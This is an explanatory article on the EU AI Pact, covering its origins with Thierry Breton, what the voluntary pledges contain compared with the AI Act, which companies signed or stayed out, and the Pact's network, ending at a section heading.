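# The EU AI Pact: voluntary pledges to comply early with the AI Act

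## Why the Commission wanted companies to comply early

The AI Pact is a voluntary scheme in which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, asks organisations to prepare for the EU's artificial intelligence law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), before it binds them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start to apply in stages, and under the original plan the last would have started three years later. The Commission calls the wait between entry into force and the date a given duty applies the "transitional period", and it promotes the Pact as a way for organisations to use that time.

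The Pact has two parts. Pillar I is an open network in which organisations of any kind, including companies, universities and public bodies, learn about the Act and exchange experience. Pillar II is a set of non-binding pledges by companies to take early steps towards compliance. The AI Office, the Commission department that also supervises general-purpose AI models, runs both. Just over a hundred companies signed the first pledges on 25 September 2024, sixteen months after an EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, announced the idea.

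### The AI Act and its original timetable

The Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or traits) and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only under strict conditions. These systems include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as the AI safety parts of certain products, such as surgical robots. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, such as making sure people know they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level, for which the Act has no such requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose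 AI models, which can do many kinds of task, like the model behind ChatGPT.

A company's obligations also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the bank is the deployer and the software firm is the provider. The provider of a high-risk system has more obligations, including risk management, technical documentation and a design that lets people oversee the system. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign someone competent to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

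The original dates stand in Article 113 of the Act, which Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces.

| Date | What was to start applying | Time after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; the duty of AI literacy (staff need the skills and knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way) | 6 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on supervision and most penalties | 12 months |
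| 2 August 2026 | Most other duties, including those for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 24 months |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI systems in regulated products | 36 months |

These were the dates companies faced when they signed in 2024, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since postponed those for high-risk systems.

The European Commission's *Recital 179* page, part of its online guide to the AI Act, gives the legislators' reasons for applying the Act in stages. The legislators brought the bans forward because they considered the risks unacceptable and wanted the bans to affect other proceedings, such as civil lawsuits, even before the enforcement bodies were in place. They set an early date for the rules on general-purpose models because the technology was developing quickly. The bodies that assess high-risk systems needed to be working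 before August 2026, so the rules on those bodies had to apply earlier.

A firm that sold recruitment software therefore had two years in which none of the high-risk requirements bound it. In one sentence, given in full on the European Commission's *Recital 178* page, the Act encourages providers of high-risk AI systems to start complying voluntarily with the relevant obligations during this transitional period. A recital is part of a law's preamble, and it explains the law without creating any duty. This one does not mention the Pact and addresses only providers of high-risk systems. The Pact so has some support in the text of the Act, but the Commission made it broader than the recital by allowing for deployers and for commitments on matters such as AI literacy.

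### A meeting in Brussels

The idea predates the recital. In the spring of 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament and the member states had not yet started negotiating over the Commission's proposal, which dated from well before that release. Jorge Liboreiro of Euronews wrote that the law could take up to three years to apply in full (Liboreiro (2023), in *'We can't afford to wait'*).

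On 24 May 2023 Breton, then commissioner for the internal market, met Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, in Brussels. Breton said afterwards that they had agreed to work with all AI developers on a voluntary pact and not to wait until the rules applied, as Foo (2023) reported for Reuters. He gave no details of what the pact would contain. It is hard to tell how much Google committed to that day. Google did not immediately answer Euronews's request for comment, and the summary in *Google asked to help with 'AI pact' by EU digital chief* (2023), from the regulatory news service MLex, says that Pichai "was asked" to help form the pact.

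Breton gave some hints to a parliamentary committee on the same day. According to Liboreiro, he defended the need for an intermediate set of rules with the "broad outlines" of the Act, such as the labelling of AI systems, which could offer "some elements of protection" in the meantime. He wanted to be firm on certain points and to anticipate the effects of the law "to some extent", without slowing innovation. That Wednesday, while Breton was seeking early compliance from large AI developers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reuters that the company might pull out of Europe if it could not comply with the Act.

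Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, also wanted something sooner. She too had met Pichai, and Foo quoted her call for a "voluntary agreement on universal rules for AI now". A week later, at an EU-US meeting in Luleå, Sweden, she proposed a voluntary code of conduct for the AI industry, to be ready within months. She told reporters there that the Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which was "way too late" (Blenkinsop, for Reuters). Her code was separate from both Breton's pact and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which followed in 2025 and has a basis in the Act.

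### The worry that a pact could replace the law

Liboreiro noted at the outset that the pact's voluntary nature would limit its reach and effectiveness. Members of the European Parliament worried instead that voluntary promises might weaken the binding rules they were about to negotiate. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, raised this concern in a debate on 13 June 2023, the day before Parliament voted on its negotiating position (European Parliament, *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)*, 2023). Benifei supported the work on both the Pact and the code of conduct, but warned that such activities were useful only as long as nobody thought of them as a substitute for binding rules. He added that Parliament would not let large companies or governments dilute the law. His colleague Dragoş Tudorache did not mention the Pact, but argued in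 the same debate that "hoping that companies will self-regulate is not enough". Kim van Sparrentak, speaking for the Greens, likewise wanted legal limits on large models such as ChatGPT instead of self-regulation.

Breton answered in his own speech to Parliament that the Pact was meant to help companies carry out the law once the legislators had adopted it, so that the transition would be easy and quick. He said it was not meant to call the deliberations into question or even to anticipate them, and that the Commission would accept no interference in the democratic process from anyone, including private interests. Five days later he promised that the Pact would be "fully aligned with the final text" of the law (Breton (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*). He also announced a trip to San Francisco to discuss it with Altman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

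This was a fair answer to Benifei, but it narrowed the Pact's purpose. In May Breton had talked about giving the public some protection before the law arrived. By mid-June he was describing help for companies with a law that was not yet final, and until it was, they would have little to comply with early. Later events also make it unlikely that the Pact weakened the Act. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, and the Commission asked for comments on its draft pledges ten days later, when the Act's text was already settled. The prospect of a pact could still have influenced the negotiations, though none of Benifei's or Breton's remarks points to an example.

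### From a call for interest to the signing

The Commission presented the Pact to a wider audience at the fourth European AI Alliance Assembly in November 2023 (Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023)). It also invited interested organisations to take part through the European Commission's *AI Pact* call for interest, which gives the official reasons for early compliance. Some requirements, notably those for high-risk systems, would apply only after a transitional period. Meanwhile, people and businesses were quickly adopting generative AI. Many companies had already taken some steps to address the risks, but the Commission considered further action urgent.

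The call also describes how companies would benefit. The Commission would publish their pledges, giving their safeguards "visibility" and "credibility", and those that moved first could gain an advantage by testing their solutions on the wider community. Companies could report what they were already doing or set out a plan to do more in stages. The Commission intended to gather interested parties in the first half of 2024 to collect ideas for the pledges, and to launch the Pact "officially" only after the Act was formally adopted.

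More than 550 organisations responded, according to Privacy World (2024), a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. By 1 August 2024, a Commission spokesperson put the number at about 700 (Kroet, in *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law*). Cisco's head of EU AI policy told Kroet that the company was "looking into signing up", and IBM's head of EU policy called the goal a good idea. Expressing interest required little of a company, however. About a hundred companies signed in September, or one for every seven that had shown interest, although some of the others may have wanted only the network and its workshops.

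Preparation of the pledges went slowly. On 6 May 2024 the Commission published more details, including the two pillars. Covington's *European Commission calls on industry to commit to the AI Pact* (2024), a note by another law firm, describes how the Commission presented early action as a contribution to the safe use of AI before that June's European elections. Companies could take precautions by themselves, but they had no pledges to sign before the vote. In early July Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at MLex, reported that the Commission had planned workshops for June and July to discuss a first draft with potential signatories, but had postponed everything until the autumn, without a set timeline, because of more urgent matters (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules*).

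The process then moved faster than that report suggested. On 22 July the Commission released draft commitments and gave organisations until 21 August to comment. According to Privacy World, it planned to consolidate the draft before a workshop on 4 September and hoped for the first signatures by October. Some companies signed five weeks after the comment period ended.

Breton resigned on 16 September 2024, nine days before companies signed the Pact, after a conflict with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. In his letter he suggested that she had gone behind his back to have France nominate someone else for the next Commission (ABC News' *A French member of the European Commission resigns*). The conflict was unrelated to the Pact, but his resignation removed the politician most closely associated with it. Bertuzzi, whom Justin Hendrix interviewed that week, expected the commissioner-designate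 for digital policy, Henna Virkkunen, to be milder towards large technology companies (Hendrix (2024), in *Thierry Breton Resigns*). He pointed out that von der Leyen's letter setting out Virkkunen's tasks named two other digital laws but not the AI Act. He also remembered Breton as someone who would propose ideas and then act as if they were already in place, which fits the long delay between the Pact's announcement and its text.

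Companies signed the pledges in Brussels on 25 September, and the European Commission announced the signing the same day in *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). The Commission added that companies could still join at any time until the Act fully applied.

The Pact was set up in stages, so writers disagree about when it began. Covington and Privacy World date the launch to November 2023, the month of the call for interest. Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, dates it to August 2024, when the Act entered into force and the draft pledges were open for comment. The Commission's 2023 plan said the official launch would come when the first companies made their pledges public, which points to the signing in September 2024. But the Commission marked the Pact's first anniversary in December 2025, apparently counting from the publication of the companies'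 commitments, which it places twelve months before an event on 15 December.

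## What the pledges say

Companies that join Pillar II sign a standard three-page text, which the EU AI Office (2024) wrote and the Dutch Senate has reproduced on its website. Every signatory makes three core commitments. It may also choose from seventeen others, ten for organisations that develop AI systems and seven for those that deploy them, and can add more later. A company can join even if it neither sells nor uses a high-risk system at the time.

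### The three core commitments

Each signatory agrees to adopt a strategy for governing AI, which should both encourage the organisation to use AI and prepare it to comply with the Act. The pledge does not specify what the strategy should contain, and the Act imposes no general duty to adopt one. The closest provision is Article 17, which applies only to providers of high-risk systems. It requires them to have a written quality management system with at least thirteen elements, including a strategy for regulatory compliance (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act).

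Signatories also agree to map, "to the extent feasible", the AI systems they provide or deploy in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk. The Act does not explicitly require such a list, but a company can hardly know which duties will apply to it without one. If a provider believes its system is not high-risk even though it falls in one of these areas, Article 6 requires the provider to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The pledge requires neither, and signatories do not have to show their lists to anyone.

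The commitment on AI literacy closely follows the wording of Article 4, but signatories agree only to "promote" AI literacy among staff. Article 4 originally required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of it. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has since brought the law closer to the pledge. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The regulation's preamble explains that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

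Some of the European Commission's summaries make the core commitments look firmer than they are. Its web page about the Pact departs from the text that companies signed by omitting "to the extent feasible" from the mapping commitment and adding "ensuring ethical and responsible AI development" to the literacy commitment. The Commission's *AI Pact pledgers achievements* calls the core pledges "mandatory commitments", but they are mandatory only in the sense that a company cannot sign the Pact without making them.

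### The additional commitments

Ten of the seventeen additional commitments anticipate the rules for high-risk systems, and seven anticipate the transparency rules in Article 50. The table pairs each commitment with the closest article of the Act. Several commitments concern deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic.

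| Additional commitment | Closest article | How the Act differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | | |
| Set up processes to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | 9 (risk management) | Providers must also test the system and keep reviewing its risks |
| Adopt policies for high-quality training, validation and testing data | 10 (data) | Providers must meet set quality criteria and examine the data for bias |
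| Build in logging, so that people can trace how a system worked | 12 (record-keeping) | Every high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Tell deployers how to use a system and what its limits and risks are | 13 (information for deployers) | The instructions must cover a fixed list of points, including accuracy |
| Put human oversight of high-risk systems in place | 14 (human oversight) | The design must let people override or stop the system |
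| Adopt policies and processes to reduce risks | 9 (risk management) | The remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI | 50(1) | Close match, with an exception for obvious cases |
| Mark AI-generated content so that others can detect it | 50(2) | The marks must be machine-readable and, as far as technically feasible, robust |
| Give deployers the means to label deepfakes | 50(4) | The labelling duty falls on deployers |
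| Give deployers the means to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest | 50(4) | The labelling duty falls on deployers |
| **Deployers** | | |
| Map foreseeable risks to the fundamental rights of the people affected | 27 (fundamental rights impact assessment) | Only public bodies and certain private deployers have this duty |
| Put human oversight of high-risk systems in place | 26(2), with 14 | Overseers must have the competence, training, authority and support they need |
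| Label deepfakes | 50(4) | Close match, with lighter rules for art and satire |
| Label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | 50(4) | Close match |
| Make sure people know when they are interacting with AI | 50(1) | The duty falls on providers |
| Explain decisions in which AI played a part and which harm a person's health, safety or rights | 86 (right to an explanation) | The person affected has a right to obtain the explanation |
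| Inform workers and their representatives about AI at the workplace | 26(7) | Employers must do this before they use a high-risk system |

In a few places the pledges go further than the law. Any deployer can promise to map risks to fundamental rights, whereas Article 27 applies to only a limited group of them. Developers can promise labelling tools that no article explicitly requires of them. Many of the commitments also cover "relevant AI systems", not just high-risk ones, but the pledge text does not define "relevant", so each company can decide how broadly to interpret it. None of the commitments concerns the practices that the Act bans.

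### How the wording limits the promise

The wording of the pledges leaves companies a lot of room, as the logging commitment shows. Under the Act, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (the European Commission's *Article 12*). A developer that chooses the matching pledge promises "best efforts" to "meet or contribute to meeting" it, "where relevant in light of future obligations" and "to the extent feasible". The developer can add logging to "all or certain AI systems", so one that added it only to a minor product could reasonably say it had kept the pledge.

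Some of this caution has a practical reason, since a firm that builds its product on another company's AI may have no control over the training data. The EU AI Office therefore allows signatories that cannot meet a commitment themselves to declare that they will contribute to it as best they can. The Act also contains soft wording, such as the requirement that data sets be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The important difference is that under the Pact a company largely judges for itself whether it has done enough, because the pledge text provides for no checks or penalties.

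The European Commission states that the pledges "do not impose any legal obligations on participants". Under the Act itself, most breaches by providers and deployers carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and people affected can complain to a national authority (Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, part of an online law library).

The Commission also says that the pledges include a timeline, but the standard text has none. It lets signatories tell the public "in general terms" how they intend to work towards their commitments, but does not require a detailed plan. Signatories agree that the AI Office may publish which commitments they have chosen. The text also provides for a report on the results twelve months later, but sets no standard for it.

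Each pledge runs from the day a company submits it until "the relevant provisions" of the Act start to apply. Those provisions start on different dates, which suggests that the pledges end one by one. The first signatories had a little over four months before the AI literacy duty took effect in February 2025. Any company that has signed since then has pledged its best efforts on AI literacy when the law already required it.

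Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, although providers of content generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The pledges on high-risk systems last longest because the matching duties in the Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The pledge text gives no calendar dates, so when the EU postponed these duties, it also extended the pledges. The pledge on governance strategy has no obvious end date because no single provision matches it.

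### What the Act requires and the pledges leave out

Even a company that signed and kept all twenty commitments would be far from ready to sell a high-risk system under the Act. Osborne Clarke's copy of the law contains a number of duties that have no counterpart in the pledges:

- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** A system must reach an appropriate level of each, and the provider must declare its accuracy in the instructions.
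- **Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18).** The provider must draw it up before the sale and keep it available to the authorities for ten years.
- **Conformity assessment (Article 43).** The provider must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity.
- **Registration (Article 49).** Providers must enter most systems for listed uses in an EU database.
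- **Monitoring and incident reporting (Articles 72 and 73).** The provider must follow how the system performs after the sale and report serious incidents. If it finds that the system breaks the rules, Article 20 obliges it to fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system.

Most of these duties would give an authority, a customer or the public something to check. The pledges mainly cover a company's internal processes and what it tells people who use or encounter its systems.

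The AI Office gives no reason for the omissions in the pledge text. Timing probably explains some of them. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus mentions delays in the technical standards for high-risk systems and in the national arrangements for assessing them, so a firm that wanted a formal conformity assessment in 2024 would have struggled to get one. Timing does not explain why the list of pledges includes nothing on accuracy or cybersecurity, since developers could have promised to test for both with the same "best efforts" wording used in the other pledges.

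### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A footnote in the pledge text excludes general-purpose AI models. In it, the EU AI Office explains that codes of practice will deal with most of the requirements for such models and that signatories should not include them in their commitments. Pledges can still cover some products built on these models. A chatbot maker, for example, can pledge to tell users that they are talking to AI and to mark the text or images it produces. The pledges do not cover how the company trained the underlying model, whether it respected copyright, or whether the model has dangerous capabilities. This is a considerable gap for a scheme that Breton first discussed with the head of Google.

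The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills much of this gap. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from nearly a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for the few that make the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, as with the Pact, but has a different legal effect, because a provider that follows the Code can rely on it to show that it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Providers that do not sign have the same duties and must demonstrate compliance in another way.

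The Pact offers nothing comparable. A signatory that had kept every pledge would still have to prove that it complies with each article, although its earlier work would presumably help. The Code is also much more specific. For example, makers of the most advanced models commit to defining in advance how much risk they will accept and to giving the AI Office a report on how they have assessed each model. Article 50 provides for further codes on marking and labelling AI-generated content, so stronger voluntary codes may eventually cover some of the pledges' topics too.

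### An example: software that screens CVs

Suppose a software firm (the provider) sells a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain (the deployer) uses it to decide whom to interview. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks in high-risk areas such as recruitment. This program would not qualify, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

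If both companies signed only the core commitments, the firm would write a governance strategy, put the program on its list of probable high-risk systems and train its staff. The chain would do the same and teach its recruiters what the program can and cannot do, which might lead them to trust its rankings less. The program itself could stay the same, and applicants would probably notice nothing.

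If both companies also made all the relevant additional commitments, the firm would look for foreseeable harms, such as lower rankings for women who have taken career breaks, and try to reduce them. It would adopt a policy on the quality of its training data, build in logging, warn the chain about the program's weaknesses and make sure people could oversee it. The chain would map the risks to applicants' rights, have recruiters oversee the rankings and inform staff representatives. Rejected applicants would get an explanation of the program's part in the decision. The commitments on deepfakes and published text would be irrelevant to both companies. If the firm then decided that logging was too expensive, the chain could complain or look for another supplier, but the AI Office could not order the firm to add it.

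Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the firm will have to do all of this for the program and meet the requirements that the pledges omit. Before selling the program, the firm must test, document and register it, and assess whether it conforms to the Act. The firm can do the assessment itself, since the Act does not currently require an outside body to assess recruitment software. If the program breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights, including those against discrimination, the firm must report this as a serious incident.

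The supermarket chain will have to follow the firm's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to overrule the program, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the program. If it has reason to think that the program endangers people's rights, the chain must stop using it and inform the firm and the authorities. The full set of pledges also includes assessing the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, which the Act does not require of the chain because Article 27 does not cover ordinary private employers.

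### From the July draft to the final text

The AI Office revised the pledges over the summer of 2024. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi called the final version diluted, while the European Commission says it reflects input from stakeholders in the Pact's network. Both descriptions could be true, because the network included many companies that would later have to keep the pledges.

The July draft already had the same structure, with core commitments for everyone and separate lists for developers and deployers. In Privacy World's summary of the draft, the governance strategy serves only to foster the uptake of AI, and the mapping commitment lacks the words "to the extent feasible". The AI Office may have added that loophole and the aim of working towards compliance with the Act later, but the summary is a short paraphrase and could easily have left both out.

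There is also some evidence that the pledges became broader. On 1 August Kroet reported that organisations would give feedback on a new draft "with a broader scope of commitments". The AI Office could still have softened the wording while lengthening the list, and companies were free to ignore everything outside the core commitments. But there is little evidence that the pledges were weakened between July and September. Bertuzzi's criticism is easier to support if the pledges are compared with the Act itself.

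## Which companies signed and which stayed out

The Commission invited companies to Brussels on 25 September 2024 to celebrate the first signatures. It announced "over a hundred" signatories, but the exact number depends on the date because it kept adding names. *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* (Stieffatre) gives a total of 115, *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* (Silicon Republic) gives 116, and an early list in *EU announces 100 signatories for AI Pact* (IRIA News) has 125 names. According to the Commission, more than half of the first signatories made commitments beyond the three core ones.

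### The first signatories

Many of the world's largest technology companies signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Samsung, Cisco and Qualcomm. The general-purpose model developers OpenAI, Aleph Alpha of Germany and Cohere of Canada also signed. Signatories from European industry included Airbus, Porsche, the truck maker Scania, the energy company Iberdrola and the software group SAP. Telecoms companies were particularly well represented, with Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, TIM, Vodafone and KPN on IRIA's list.

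Few financial companies signed at first. The early list contains no bank, although the Commission named banking among the signatories' sectors. The closest signatories were the payments company Mastercard and the Norwegian insurer Gjensidige. The insurers Allianz and Generali and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo had joined by the spring of 2025.

Some lesser-known signatories matter more for the Pact's purpose because they work in areas that the Act treats as high-risk. Workday and Beamery sell software for recruiting and managing staff, Adecco is a staffing agency, and Corsight AI makes facial recognition software. Other signatories earn money from compliance, so a place on the Commission's list is also good advertising for them. Credo AI and Saidot sell tools for AI governance, and DEKRA and DNV test and certify products.

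A company's name on the list does not always mean the whole group has signed. Amazon appears as "Amazon Europe Core", one of its European subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether the pledges also cover its cloud business.

### What the signatories chose

In an update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it had signed up to the Pact's "three core commitments" and listed them. It said the Pact's focus on AI literacy, adoption and governance "targets the right priorities" for spreading the benefits of AI widely.

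OpenAI mentioned no additional commitments, although the transparency pledges would have suited ChatGPT and its image generators. The company did not explain why it left them out.

Other firms said less, and Snap, Google and Microsoft named no specific commitments. Kroet's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories* quotes Snap, the company behind Snapchat, as saying that its values and ongoing efforts were "fundamentally aligned" with the Act's objective. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Spurns EU's Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* (2024) reported that Google and Microsoft confirmed the day before the event that they would sign. Deutsche Telekom's web page *The EU AI Act at Telekom* describes the three core measures but does not indicate whether the German operator chose any others.

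The European Commission's public list of signatories gives only the companies' names, so readers can't tell whether Google made three commitments or twenty. The AI Office could have published each company's choices, since signatories agree to let it do so. In July 2026 the Commission reported that "over half" of the signatories had made additional commitments, the same proportion it had given when the list was half as long. That half includes companies that promised only to label deepfakes as well as those that made all seventeen additional commitments.

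### How the list grew

About 200 companies had signed by the spring of 2025, according to *AI-pakten*, the Swedish version of the European Commission's web page on the Pact. In December the Commission reported more than 230 signatories, with new ones joining every week (European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025)). It still reported "more than 230" in July 2026.

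The July list has 250 names, although a few groups appear more than once. IKEA, for example, is listed separately from Ingka, its largest retailer. Even if every name counts as a separate company, growth has slowed. The list gained about 85 names in roughly its first six months and about 50 in the next fifteen. Later signatories include Capgemini, eBay, the Norwegian energy company Equinor and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras.

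Hardly any companies have left the pact. Of the 125 names on IRIA's early list, only Chemistree was no longer listed in July 2026. This is not surprising, since staying on the list requires very little of a company.

The European Commission published a breakdown of the signatories in December 2025. In a note, it accounts for the shares missing from its main figures.

| | Group | Share of signatories |
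|---|---|---|
| **Region** | European Union | 63% |
| | United States | 23% |
| | Elsewhere | 14% |
| **Role** | Both provider and deployer | 63% |
| | Deployer only | 18% |
| | Provider only | 14% |
| | Neither | 5% |
| **Sector** | Software | 37% |
| | IT services | 19% |
| | Cloud or telecoms | 13% |
| | Industry or energy | 12% |
| | Other | 19% |

Almost seven in ten signatories work in software, IT services, cloud computing or telecoms. Banks, insurers, healthcare companies and retailers presumably share the 19% listed under "other". Many of the Act's high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, take place in organisations like these, so the Pact has been better at reaching companies that sell AI than those that buy it. A large share of signatories are both providers and deployers, but this does little to change that conclusion, because a software company that uses AI in its own offices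 is also a deployer.

### The companies that stayed out

In 2023 Breton met or planned to meet the heads of Google, OpenAI and Meta about the Pact. Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not. Apple, Anthropic and TikTok were also missing from the signatories (Cuthbertson (2024), *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact*). ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU's AI Pact* (2024) also listed the chip maker Nvidia, the music service Spotify and the French model developer Mistral as absent, and Bustamante's *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact* (2024) added the social network X. None of these eight companies was on the list of signatories in July 2026.

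Only Meta's reasons for staying out are well documented. The day before the signing, a spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the company was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time" and might join later. In a longer statement that Cuthbertson quoted, Meta warned that the EU could miss a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" if it lost sight of AI's potential for innovation and competition.

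The first reason is not very convincing, because the core commitments would have been useful compliance work for Meta anyway. Signing would mainly have added a public promise and a report a year later. Meta also had a political reason not to sign. Digitimes' *Apple, Meta yet to sign on EU's AI Pact* reported that the company was campaigning against what it considered fragmented and unpredictable regulation in Europe. Meta had also paused the launch of its AI assistant there after the Irish data protection authority intervened. However, Meta did not link the campaign to its decision.

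Apple's position is less clear. AppleInsider reported that the company had not explained its absence. Neowin's *Apple, Meta refuse to join EU's AI Pact*, citing Politico, reports that Apple was working directly with the EU authorities instead. This may be a misunderstanding, because according to 9to5Mac's *Apple rejects new AI pact in EU*, Apple had described itself as "engaged" with EU regulators over a different issue, how to bring its Apple Intelligence features to European users. Apple was withholding those features because of another law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on large online platforms.

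The other six appear to have given no public explanation. ETCentric repeats TechCrunch's observation that Mistral was among the AI Act's fiercest critics, which might be relevant, but Mistral did not give this as a reason. Bustamante describes X, Meta and Apple as sceptical of the EU's AI laws without quoting any of them. Headlines about companies "refusing" or "rejecting" the Pact therefore go further than the evidence in most cases. A company may have turned the Commission down, put off a decision or never seriously considered signing.

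The absences affected how the press received the Pact. Morucci (2024) wrote in *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI* that they did "not bode well" for the effectiveness of the European rules. The Commission answered that the Pact was voluntary, that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed, and that companies would have to do the work later anyway. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that private companies were "entitled to make their own decisions" and that more would sign over time. The number of signatories did grow, but without the best-known absentees.

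### Did model developers have too little to pledge?

Anthropic and Mistral did not sign. This could be because they are best known for their general-purpose models, which the EU AI Office told signatories to leave out of their commitments. But OpenAI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha were in much the same position and signed. Anthropic and Mistral could also have made the core commitments, and some of the additional ones would have suited their chatbots, Claude and Le Chat.

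The explanation is even weaker for some other absentees. TikTok, for instance, could have pledged to label deepfakes or provide tools for labelling them. A lack of staff is also unlikely to explain the absences, since many signatories are very small firms.

More plausibly, model developers had little to gain from the Pact. The Code of Practice covers their main product and, unlike the Pact, helps them show that they comply with the law. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies signing the Code could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

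The list of companies that signed the Code fits this explanation. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. Only nine of them were also on the Pact's list that July: Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Cohere, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Open Hippo and OpenAI. The other twelve, which include Anthropic, Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, were willing to sign a voluntary EU scheme with more specific requirements than the Pact's. But the Code came ten months after the first Pact signatures, so it cannot fully explain their decisions in September 2024.

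Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. Apple and Nvidia are not on the list of signatories, and Meta declined to sign. Companies can comply with the Act without signing the Code, so Meta's refusal does not contradict what it said about the Pact in 2024. But it suggests that being busy with compliance was not Meta's only reason for staying out of the Pact.

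### What a missing signature shows

Anthropic, Mistral and Nvidia, which stayed out of the Pact, have since signed other voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 executives from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI in check, which, like the Pact, has no legal force (Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026)). In November Anthropic and Mistral joined OpenAI and Microsoft in signing French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, in which companies promise shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Anthropic and Nvidia also signed the Dumfries House Principles, a British-led set of ten principles for responsible AI development, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The three companies evidently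 do not object to voluntary pledges in general, but their views on the Pact itself are still unknown.

A company that didn't sign either chose not to make a public promise to the Commission about the AI Act or never got round to making one. This is of some political interest for companies as large as Apple and Meta, which certainly knew about the Pact, but it doesn't affect any company's legal duties. X and TikTok have to meet the same requirements as Google for the same kind of system, on the same dates.

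Whether a company signed is also a poor guide to how well it has prepared. Deutsche Telekom has trained its employees in AI since 2018 and has included an ethics assessment in its reviews of AI technologies since 2020, so it was already meeting part of the core commitments when it signed. A company outside the Pact could have similar programmes. OpenAI promised three mostly internal steps that Anthropic could have taken without signing.

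## What the network and the reports produced, and how the deadlines moved

In December 2025 the AI Pact had 3,265 members, according to the European Commission. About 7% of them had signed the pledges, and the rest belonged only to Pillar I, the open network.

### How the network works

Pillar I is open to any organisation. The AI Office runs webinars on what the Act requires and how to prepare for it. Members can share their practices and internal policies, which the AI Office may publish if they agree. The European Commission says that, in return, the AI Office learns about good practices and the problems members run into. The AI Office also runs workshops for companies under Pillar II.

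By December 2025 the AI Office had held seven webinars with over 36,000 views, or about 5,000 each. That is a large audience for sessions on a technical law, but view counts don't measure how many different people watched or whether their organisations then did anything differently. The Commission says the webinars helped it develop an online information platform about the Act and a help desk. Organisations outside the Pact can use both.

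### A collection of training practices

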